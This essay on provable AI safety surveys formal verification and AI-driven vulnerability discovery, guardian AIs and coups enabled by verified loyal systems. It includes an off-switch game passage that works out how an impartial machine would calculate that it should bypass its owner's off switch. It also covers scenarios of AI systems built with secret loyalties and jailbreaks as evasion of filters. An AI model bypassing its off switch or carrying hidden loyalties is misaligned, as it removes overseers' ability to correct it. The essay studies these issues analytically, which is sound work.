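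Heiser notes that the kernel's proof itself assumes that the hardware, the start-up code and a small amount of low-level code are correct. The proof covers only one processor core, and it doesn't rule out timing leaks, in which a program learns a secret from how long something takes. Coopersmith (2026), in *Re: 432 Linux kernel CVEs*, points to Spectre and Meltdown, two attacks that exploited processors. Formal proofs gave no protection against them because the processors did not behave as the models assumed.

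In March 2026 Heiser wrote that, given its assumptions, the verification rules out kernel crashes. In July, *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) announced a fix for a critical flaw that let a program crash the kernel on some Arm processors. The flaw affected every earlier version, including verified ones. It was in cache-management code that the proof had assumed to be correct. An attacker would have needed unusual privileges, which the two common toolkits for building on seL4 don't grant. The same release fixed a worse flaw that let an attacker take over the kernel completely, but only in an unverified configuration.

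Both flaws were in places that the proof explicitly did not cover. Defenders can therefore concentrate their testing on a short list of assumptions, but attackers can read the same list.

### Finding flaws and ruling them out

AI has made software flaws much easier to find since April 2026. That month, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that Anthropic's new model, Mythos Preview, could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. An older model had turned a set of flaws in Firefox into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

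One bug it found had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. OpenBSD numbers the data it receives with 32-bit integers and subtracts them to see which comes first. If two numbers are about 2 billion apart, the subtraction overflows. An attacker could crash the computer by choosing a number that the system treated as both below one limit and above a higher one. The error is similar to the one in Java's absolute-value function. A thousand runs of the model on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and found several dozen other problems.

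A tool like this is as useful to an attacker as to a defender. When Carlini and colleagues wrote, software maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the flaws the model had found. Google has since identified what it believes is the first case of criminals using AI to develop attack code for an unknown flaw. The criminals planned to use the code widely, and Google may have stopped them in time. Publishing a fix can also help attackers. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack, which leaves less time to install the patch.

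*Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that public disclosures of software flaws in 2026 had passed 100,000 by November 13, over twice the total for 2025. Outages then hit Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase and two US government agencies within a week, and the rush to install patches may have caused them. Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, saw signs that the surge had peaked. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to eventually have the advantage, because they can fix bugs before releasing new code, but warn that attackers may have it for a while.

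Finding flaws one at a time may never be enough for a defender. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws and the defender fixes 99% of them, leaving ten. If an attacker has an independent 50% chance of finding each of the ten, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.5^10, or about 99.9%. The defender would do better if both used similar AI, because the attacker would then mostly find flaws that the defender had already fixed.

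A proof can rule out a whole class of flaws at once. If it shows that no input can make a program write outside its own memory, an attacker won't find one that does. Ammann argues that verified software could let defenders leave the "cat-and-mouse game" with attackers altogether, whereas an AI system that only finds bugs helps both sides.

Until recently this was too expensive for most software. The first proof of seL4's correctness took 11 person-years for 8,500 lines of code. In October, Anthropic announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 widely used open-source libraries (*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). The proofs rule out memory errors for any input of up to 64 megabytes, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic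 развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). While attempting them, Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that years of automated testing had missed.

These proofs cover code compiled for RISC-V processors, while most servers and personal computers have x86 or Arm processors, which run differently compiled code. Verifying x86 code is harder, but *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof that covers a complete x86 program running on Linux.

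A proof also rules out only the class of flaws it covers. HotHardware's *Google Detects First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit Used by Threat Actors* explains that the criminals' attack code Google found got past two-factor login by exploiting a mistake in the targeted program's logic. A proof that a program makes no memory errors would not rule out that kind of mistake.

Trying to prove a program correct can also help attackers, because the step where the proof fails may reveal a flaw they can exploit if nobody has fixed it. Defenders gain an advantage only once the verified version is running on the machines they need to protect.

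### Attacks that need no software flaw

Tegmark and Omohundro note that for 15 years, the code that was supposed to prevent an unauthorised launch of US nuclear missiles was "00000000". Engineers could have correctly proved that nobody could launch a missile without the code, but the proof would have offered almost no protection because the code was so easy to guess.

Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI to be able to manipulate people by persuasion, bribery or blackmail, so they don't want any small group to be able to cause a catastrophe. They would have secure hardware check precise conditions before any dangerous action. This is better than checking a password because the conditions apply no matter who gives the order.

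An electricity grid, one of Ammann's examples, shows how this could work. Suppose a power line can safely carry 500 megawatts. A verified controller could refuse any command that might push more than that through the line, even if the command came with the chief engineer's password. But a thief with the password could still give any command that the specification allows. That might include switching off the supply to a town, because engineers sometimes have to do that.

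The controller also can't protect the line from someone who blows up a pylon, because the proof covers only software. An attacker who finds the software too difficult to break may switch to explosives. Forcing that switch still helps the public somewhat, because one person with a computer can attack a thousand substations at once, while explosives require people and transport for each one.

Old systems are a more ordinary problem. Many factories and hospitals use equipment whose maker has closed or no longer issues updates. Engineers can put some of it behind a verified barrier, as Boeing did with the helicopter's camera, but someone has to pay for this at every site. A powerful attacker can look for sites that have no barrier.

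### Guardian AIs and Dalrymple's plan

Even if every target were harder to attack, an attacker could keep trying. Guardian AIs are safe AI systems that would watch for dangerous ones and help people stop them. The main argument for them is that the damage attackers can do depends on how strong they are relative to the defenders. A single modern warship could have ruled the seas in 1800, but today any large navy could sink it. If responsible builders control most of the world's computing, a lone AI system with bad aims may be similarly outmatched.

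Yudkowsky argues that somebody must use safe AI in this way, because a safe system used only for medical research would not stop a careless laboratory from building an unsafe one a few months later. He therefore thinks the first builders need to carry out a "pivotal act", an action big enough to stop anyone else from building an unsafe system. His usual example is destroying all the world's GPUs, which he offers to show how much power the task would take, not as a plan. He doubts that any AI system weak enough to be easy to trust could carry out a pivotal act.

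Dalrymple's more cooperative plan, first published in 2022, aims to end the "acute risk period", the years in which one careless or hostile builder could cause a global catastrophe. People would use AI to help build a formal model of the relevant parts of the world. Representatives of different groups would then negotiate a specification, which would need to cover enough of what people value to rule out catastrophes, but not everything. A powerful AI system would propose ways to make the world safer, and people would act on a proposal only if a verifier found that it met the specification.

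This removes much of the danger of trusting a single laboratory and its AI system, but it makes the task harder because the verifier needs a world model that covers everything the plan affects. Replacing the software in power stations mostly affects machines, which engineers can model, whereas stopping hidden laboratories affects people, who are harder to model because they will lie, hide and fight back. The parts of Dalrymple's plan that protect targets such as power stations are therefore the easiest to guarantee. Ammann also expects the method to become strategically important first by securing critical infrastructure, which would reduce the damage that hostile people or AI systems could do while the larger problems remain unsolved.

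### If attack is cheaper or faster

Guardian AIs could have far more resources than an attacker and still lose. Suppose defenders have 99 units of computing, the attacker has one, and countering one unit of attack takes ten units of defence. The defenders have more than enough to protect one area, but they have to defend software, electricity, food, human health and more. If they split their 99 units equally among ten areas, each gets 9.9, and an attacker who puts everything into one area can win there.

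Good intelligence is valuable because defenders who learn where an attack is coming can move their resources there. The cost of defence also varies greatly between areas. A verified program is expensive to produce but free to copy, while protecting eight billion people from a new virus requires supplying protection to each of them.

Speed may matter more than resources. Suppose a malicious program spreads between computers, and the number infected doubles every minute. It would reach a million machines in about 20 minutes. If a guardian AI responds five minutes later because a verifier has to check its plan, it faces 32 times as many infected machines.

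Engineers can reduce this delay by verifying some responses in advance. For example, they could prove that disconnecting an infected computer never switches off a patient's ventilator, and the guardian could then disconnect one immediately. But a new kind of attack may need a response that nobody has verified, and the attacker's system doesn't have to wait for approval. The guardian's owners will then be tempted to switch off the verifier, as a laboratory racing its competitors might.

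### When defence becomes domination

A guardian AI has to find Dr. Evil to stop him before he attacks. This could mean watching private computers, laboratories and conversations all over the world, most of them belonging to innocent people. The guardian may then have to act on machines without their owners' consent. An AI system that could destroy every GPU in the world could probably also take over the world, whatever its builders intended.

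A specification could limit the guardian to protecting the networks of people who asked for it, or to reporting suspected threats to a court. Either rule would make the guardian much less dangerous, but under the first it would never detect an unsafe system in an isolated building, and under the second it could act only as fast as the judges did. A guardian with enough freedom to stop every attack would itself be a serious danger if its specification were wrong.

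### When one failure is enough

How strong the defence must be depends on what happens when it fails. A criminal who breaks into one hospital's computers does real harm, but the hospital can restore its data and others can fix the flaw. Society survives thousands of such failures every year and learns from them.

In 2019 Nick Bostrom proposed the vulnerable world hypothesis, that at some level of technology civilisation will almost certainly be devastated unless it becomes much better at preventing dangerous acts. By devastation he meant something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or the loss of half the world's economic output for more than a decade. He asked readers to imagine that physicists had discovered an easy way to make a nuclear bomb from common materials. Most people would never make one, but among billions a few would, and cities might not survive.

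In such a world, stopping almost every attack is not enough if people make, say, 100 attempts, each with the same independent chance of success, and a single success would be a global catastrophe.

| Share of attempts that defenders stop | Chance that all 100 fail |
|---|---|
| 99% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 90% |
| 99.99% | 99% |

Protection has to work every time if a single attack can devastate the world and nobody can stop it once it has begun. If a small group can carry out such an attack, many people might try it. Most cyberattacks don't meet these conditions, although one that shut down many countries' power grids for months might. An engineered virus is more likely to meet them, since it copies itself and no one can recall it.

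Nobody knows whether Bostrom's hypothesis is true. If it is false, verified infrastructure and guardian AIs could eventually make premise 4 false by limiting the damage a lone attacker with powerful AI could do. If it is true, defenders would need something close to the bottom row of the table in every area where such an attack is possible. Bostrom's own suggestions for a vulnerable world include much stronger global government and policing that could watch everyone all the time. For pandemics, Ammann's stored antibodies would be a less oppressive alternative that could turn an unstoppable attack into one doctors can contain.

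## Guarantees that serve an owner with bad aims

An owner with bad aims could also have a guarantee, because a proof shows that a system meets its specification, regardless of who wrote the specification or why. If the engineers had set the battery's temperature limit at 90 degrees instead of 60, the verifier would have proved that the battery stays within that limit just as well.

Stuart Russell's version of provable safety looks harder to abuse because nobody writes a fixed goal into the machine. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, which it learns from people's behaviour. The mathematical version is called an assistance game. A person and a machine act in the same environment and both aim to satisfy the person's preferences, but only the person knows what they are. In the best solutions, Russell notes, the machine has an incentive to ask questions and the person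 has an incentive to teach it.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a simple game of this kind. A machine with a plan can carry it out without asking, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait. If it waits, the person either lets the plan go ahead or switches the machine off.

Suppose the plan is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. The person knows which value is correct, but the machine doesn't.

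| Machine's choice | Average value to the person |
|---|---|
| Act without asking | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4 |
| Switch itself off | 0 |
| Ask and wait | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 |

Waiting is best because the person stops the plan exactly when it would do harm. In general, waiting beats the next best option by the smaller of the expected benefit lost by switching off (here 0.8 × 10 = 8) and the expected harm risked by acting (here 0.2 × 20 = 4). Neither amount can be negative, so the machine never gains by disabling its off switch.

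This theorem assumes a rational person. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth 8 − 12e, which drops below 4 once e is more than a third. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to offer the toddler an off switch.

The theorem doesn't assume that the person has good aims. Suppose he is a criminal who plans to black out a town and demand a ransom. The attack is worth +10 to him if he gets away with it and −20 if the police trace him, and only he knows how well he has covered his tracks. Every number in the table stays the same, and the town's losses don't enter the calculation. The machine asks for his approval, and he gives it whenever the attack is safe for him, so he has an obedient helper.

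The guarantee may even make the attack worthwhile. If the police had a 40% chance of tracing Dr. Evil, a machine that acted without asking would be worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 to him, and he would do better not to use it. A machine that asked first would be worth 6.

*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that better alignment makes some catastrophic misuse easier, because nobody can carry out a long plan with a powerful system that doesn't reliably share their goals. A system that adapts when those goals change is more useful to a schemer, and a machine that keeps learning what its owner wants does this. But the paper also finds a gap in the argument. If the system's "alignment target", meaning the people whose goals it is supposed to share, includes everyone whose interests count morally, nobody is left outside it to be a victim.

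### Everyone's preferences

Russell gives the same answer, since by "human preferences" he means those of people in general. But much of the mathematics still concerns one person. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), for example, defines the game around a single human's objective.

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang et al., 2020) considers a machine that serves many people and maximises the sum of their payoffs. If the blackout lowers the payoff of each of the town's 1,000 residents by 1 unit and raises Dr. Evil's by 10, the sum falls by 990, so the machine refuses.

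Dr. Evil then has a reason to lie. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined "utility monsters", who feel joy and misery so much more strongly than other people that a rule to maximise total happiness gives them nearly everything. BBC Science Focus' *How to make AI that works, for us* warns that even if no such monsters exist, the rule can tempt people to pretend to be one. If Dr. Evil convinced the machine that the blackout was worth 2,000 units to him, the total would be +1,000.

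One remedy is to make people lose more than they gain by pretending. Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), in a follow-up also called *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, had people do some of the work themselves before the machine took over, so that their choices showed what they valued. Suppose someone who pretends loses 4 units for each day they work alone and gains 1 unit for each day the machine works. They are then better off being honest if they work more than a fifth of the days. The method is elegant, but it gets honest choices by leaving people with some of the work they bought the machine to do.

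The machine also needs a weight for each person's preferences. In slides published by the Future of Life Institute (2019), Russell cites a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. It implies that if people have the same beliefs about the future, any policy that can't be improved for one person without hurting another maximises some weighted sum of their preferences. The theorem doesn't specify the weights. If Dr. Evil gets full weight and each resident gets a thousandth of that, the blackout scores 10 − 1 = 9 and the machine goes ahead. Russell would also give no weight to sadism or envy. That would exclude any pleasure Dr. Evil took in the town's misery, but not his interest in the ransom.

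An owner like Dr. Evil would not install a version of the AI that gives everyone's interests equal weight, and ordinary customers might not either. Russell's slides list the "Somalia problem", in which a household robot with impartial aims might not cook its owner's dinner because people in Somalia need its help more.

An impartial machine also has less reason to obey its owner. Take the plan in the table again, but let +10 and −20 be its value to the public, and suppose the owner profits only from the harmful version. The owner will then approve the plan exactly when it is harmful, so asking is worth 0.2 × (−20) = −4, while acting without asking is worth 4. The machine would therefore calculate that it should bypass the off switch. This protects people from a selfish owner if the machine has judged the public's preferences correctly, but it also prevents the owner from correcting the machine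 if it has misjudged them. A court or public agency could control the switch instead, but few owners would volunteer for that, so the law would probably have to require the impartial version.

### A verified, loyal army

A law is little help when the owner is the government, or is strong enough to replace it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, observe that even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse an order. AI systems that replaced these people could be loyal to one leader. Davidson and colleagues also warn that the head of an AI company could have its systems build secret loyalty into their successors, until some of those successors controlled weapons. They warn too that a few people could keep for themselves the systems that are best at strategy, hacking and weapons design. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) sketches a similar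 case, in which a company executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to the next model and gradually use it to consolidate power.

According to Davidson and colleagues, the risk of a coup exists whether or not researchers learn to align AI, although a leader is less likely to attempt one with systems that are obviously unreliable. A guarantee would remove that deterrent. With it, the leader could also be sure that the supplier had not secretly made the systems loyal to itself.

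Nobody can prove that a frontier model is loyal, but engineers could prove that the software around it enforces a simple rule, such as "carry out only orders signed with the president's key." That rule is easy to specify and feasible to verify. "Carry out only lawful orders" is neither, because it would require a formal theory of the law. This gives autocrats an advantage, since obedience to one person is much easier to formalise than justice. But "carry out only orders signed by three of these five officials" is nearly as easy to formalise. Davidson and colleagues want rules like this, under which no single person directs enough military AI to stage a coup, and they want governments to buy military AI systems from several suppliers.

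Dividing power works only if the parts are really separate. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) treats this as a mathematical problem about "hitting sets". Imagine that a country has three ways to stop a coup, each of which fails if any one of its components fails:

- The courts can order a shutdown through cloud company X.
- Parliament can cut off funds through a payment system that also runs on X.
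- A second army command can act through satellite company Y.

Someone who controls X and Y can block all three safeguards. The safeguards appear independent but depend on two companies, and verifying each one separately wouldn't reveal that dependence.

The danger exists in democracies as well as dictatorships. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compares six AI systems in countries ranging from the United States to China and finds features that enable authoritarian control in both kinds of regime. But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that concentrated power alone doesn't show that a catastrophe would follow. A full argument has to explain how the power becomes harmful and why courts, elections or rivals fail to correct it. The work on coups offers such an explanation, but mostly for AI that is much more capable than today's and runs inside armies and ministries.

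In the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *Steve Omohundro on Provably Safe AGI* (2023), the host asked Omohundro what would happen if a totalitarian state controlled the rules in the hardware. Omohundro said he had only initial thoughts. He would put something like the US Bill of Rights at the top of the hierarchy of meta-contracts and require a proof that every lower contract is consistent with it. But he said different societies would choose different values, and if totalitarian forces took charge of the system, "that's not gonna be a good thing". This leaves the problem unsolved, because a verifier can prove that the lower contracts agree with the top one just as easily when the top one is "obey the leader". Whoever controls the chips' rules could therefore use the same system against the people it was meant to protect.

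### Safety methods in other hands

The physicist Michael Nielsen argues more broadly in *ASI existential risk* (2025) that people can easily repurpose the techniques for building safe systems to build less safe ones. For example, a method for making a model follow its developer's wishes can also make a model follow the wishes of an army or a criminal group.

There is good evidence that safety methods can serve an owner with bad aims. Constitutional AI is a training method in which a model gives feedback on answers according to a written list of principles. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that its inventors admitted the method makes it "easier to train pernicious systems". *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026) describes cases from China. The internet regulator there reportedly requires developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000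 prompts that a model must refuse, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Models are taught to refuse these prompts by the same method that teaches them to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions.

Formal guarantees could make such control harder to escape. Some people regard jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's restrictions, as a safeguard for freedom, much like the private networks citizens use to get past internet censorship. Ball and Hackemann report this view without endorsing it. A filter proven to stop every jailbreak would remove that safeguard, whether it blocked nerve gas recipes or the history of Tiananmen Square.

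World models can be repurposed too. On the Future of Life Institute podcast, Omohundro described a system for designing harmless molecules that scored each one's toxicity. When someone reversed the sign of the score, the system produced nerve poisons. Ammann's proposed check on DNA orders has a similar weakness, because a reliable model of which proteins let a virus into human cells would also help someone design such a virus. The developers would have to keep parts of the model secret, which would make it harder for outsiders to check.

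Nielsen also argues that alignment work brings dangerous abilities closer while doing nothing about the people who will misuse them. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of answers shape a model's behaviour, began as alignment research. It made ChatGPT polite enough to become hugely popular, and that success helped to start an AI race. Nielsen compares working on alignment to a swimmer training only arm strength, which helps up to a point but is rarely enough to win medals.

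This argument assumes that the main danger is the power that AI gives people, and that control over AI does little to reduce it. The first assumption is plausible, but the second is too strong. If an uncontrolled system could also cause a catastrophe, work that prevents this has a benefit to weigh against the lost time, and Nielsen accepts that such work reduces some risks. Ball and Hackemann share his worry about misuse but still oppose stopping alignment research, because criminals and terrorists would find models without safeguards much more useful. They also note that a determined censor has other tools, such as banning foreign models.

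Nielsen's own test for research is whether it builds capacity outside AI companies instead of making those companies more powerful. Proofs can do either. Verified open-source software for hospitals and power grids easily passes, but a guarantee would fail if it made customers comfortable handing more decisions to one company's model.

### A climb to Armageddon

Three philosophers argue that safety measures can increase the eventual harm even if nobody repurposes them. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, a paper subtitled *A Climb to Armageddon?*, imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk won't prevent the fall, but it will help her climb higher first, so it would be kinder to refuse. They apply the same reasoning to AI in four premises:

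1. A serious safety failure will happen.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the result.
3. Safety measures make AI more powerful, on average, by the time it first fails.
4. People shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse.

It follows that people shouldn't adopt the safety measures. Arithmetic can give surprisingly strong support for this conclusion. Suppose a failure this year would do 1 unit of damage, and this damage grows by half each year as AI becomes more powerful.

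| Chance of failure each year | Expected damage from the first failure |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 units |
| 40% | 4 units |
| 10% at first, then halving every year | about 0.35 units |

Reducing the yearly chance of failure from 50% to 40% delays the first failure by only six months on average, but doubles the expected damage. In the third row, the yearly chance falls fast enough that the chance of ever having a failure is only about 19%, so the first premise is false.

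Cappelen and colleagues call the hope in the third row "Optimistic Optimism" and give three reasons to doubt it. First, safety depends on fallible people and devices, which limits how reliable it can get. Second, near-perfect safety requires ever finer control, which isn't needed to cause damage. Third, even if safety and danger grow at the same rate, danger will eventually get ahead briefly. Proofs partly answer the second reason, since one proof can rule out a whole class of failures. They don't answer the first, because people still have to choose the specification and check the world model.

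Another reply is that later failures matter too. Cappelen and colleagues describe a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and then a city of 400,000. Someone who can save only the village should obviously do so, even though the first successful attack will then be 15 times larger. People may also learn from one failure how to prevent the next. Cappelen and colleagues accept the point about the village but doubt that it applies to AI, because apparent safety attracts investment and might bring the worst disaster sooner.

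The second premise is weaker than it looks. Cappelen and colleagues concede that once a fall would be fatal, climbing higher makes it no worse, though they think the harm from an AI failure may have no such maximum. They also concede that handles fixed to the rock could be a great idea, because the climber can grab them as she falls. A verified limit on what a power station will do is like those handles, because it reduces the damage from an AI failure however powerful the AI is. The argument also doesn't apply to door locks or sterile surgical instruments, because these don't make burglars or scalpels more dangerous.

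Cappelen and colleagues' argument is a good one when a guarantee leads people to hand over more power to AI. If a ruler automates the whole army instead of a tenth of it because the AI has been proved obedient, the first bad order, or the first flaw that the proof didn't cover, will do far more harm.

### Promises that rivals can check

Even if a bad owner writes the specification, other people can read it. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* counts this among the method's main advantages. The public can argue over an explicit, formal specification and ideally decide it together. By contrast, nobody can be sure how a written constitution for a chatbot will affect its behaviour. Ball and Hackemann report that Elon Musk's chatbot Grok shifted towards his political views, apparently because its hidden instructions were changed. If the law required a published specification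 and a proof that the running system met it, outsiders would notice a change like that. Such a proof is not yet feasible for a chatbot, but it might be for the software that decides which orders a drone accepts.

Publishing a system's rules helps only where people can act on what they read. A dictator might be happy to publish the rule that every drone obeys the president, since it would frighten the opposition.

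Proofs could be more useful between rivals who agree to check each other's certificates, but their systems are often secret. A zero-knowledge proof addresses this by showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A standard illustration uses two balls that look identical to a colour-blind inspector. A friend says that one is red and the other green. The inspector hides the balls, may swap them, and shows them again, and the friend has to say whether they were swapped. A friend who is bluffing will guess right half the time, so the chance of getting through 20 rounds is about one in a million. The inspector is then convinced that the colours differ but still doesn't know which ball is red.

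A DNA company could use the same kind of technique to prove that a secret order had passed its screening. Ammann argues that promises based on evaluations and red-teaming are much harder to trust unless the parties share commercially or militarily sensitive data. Two hostile states could agree that neither side's drones will approach the other's missile-warning radars, and each could prove that its secret software obeys this rule. They would still need secure hardware to show that their drones run the software the proof covers.

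An agreement that can be verified mathematically protects only the people whose interests the parties care about. Two dictatorships could use the same mathematics to verify that each is keeping a promise to track down the other's exiles.

Davidson and colleagues think even powerful leaders have good reason to support protection against coups while nobody knows who would win. Suppose three factions have an equal chance of using AI to seize a country. To each faction, victory is worth 100, defeat is worth −200, and sharing power is worth 0. A struggle is worth 100/3 − 400/3 = −100 to each, so all three should prefer a verified rule that no military system obeys one faction alone. A faction that believed its chance of winning was above two thirds would reject the rule.

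*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that if AI makes growth accelerate, a small early lead could become a very large one, even if everyone is on the same growth path. The factions are therefore most likely to agree before any of them is clearly ahead, so the engineers would need the proofs ready by then.
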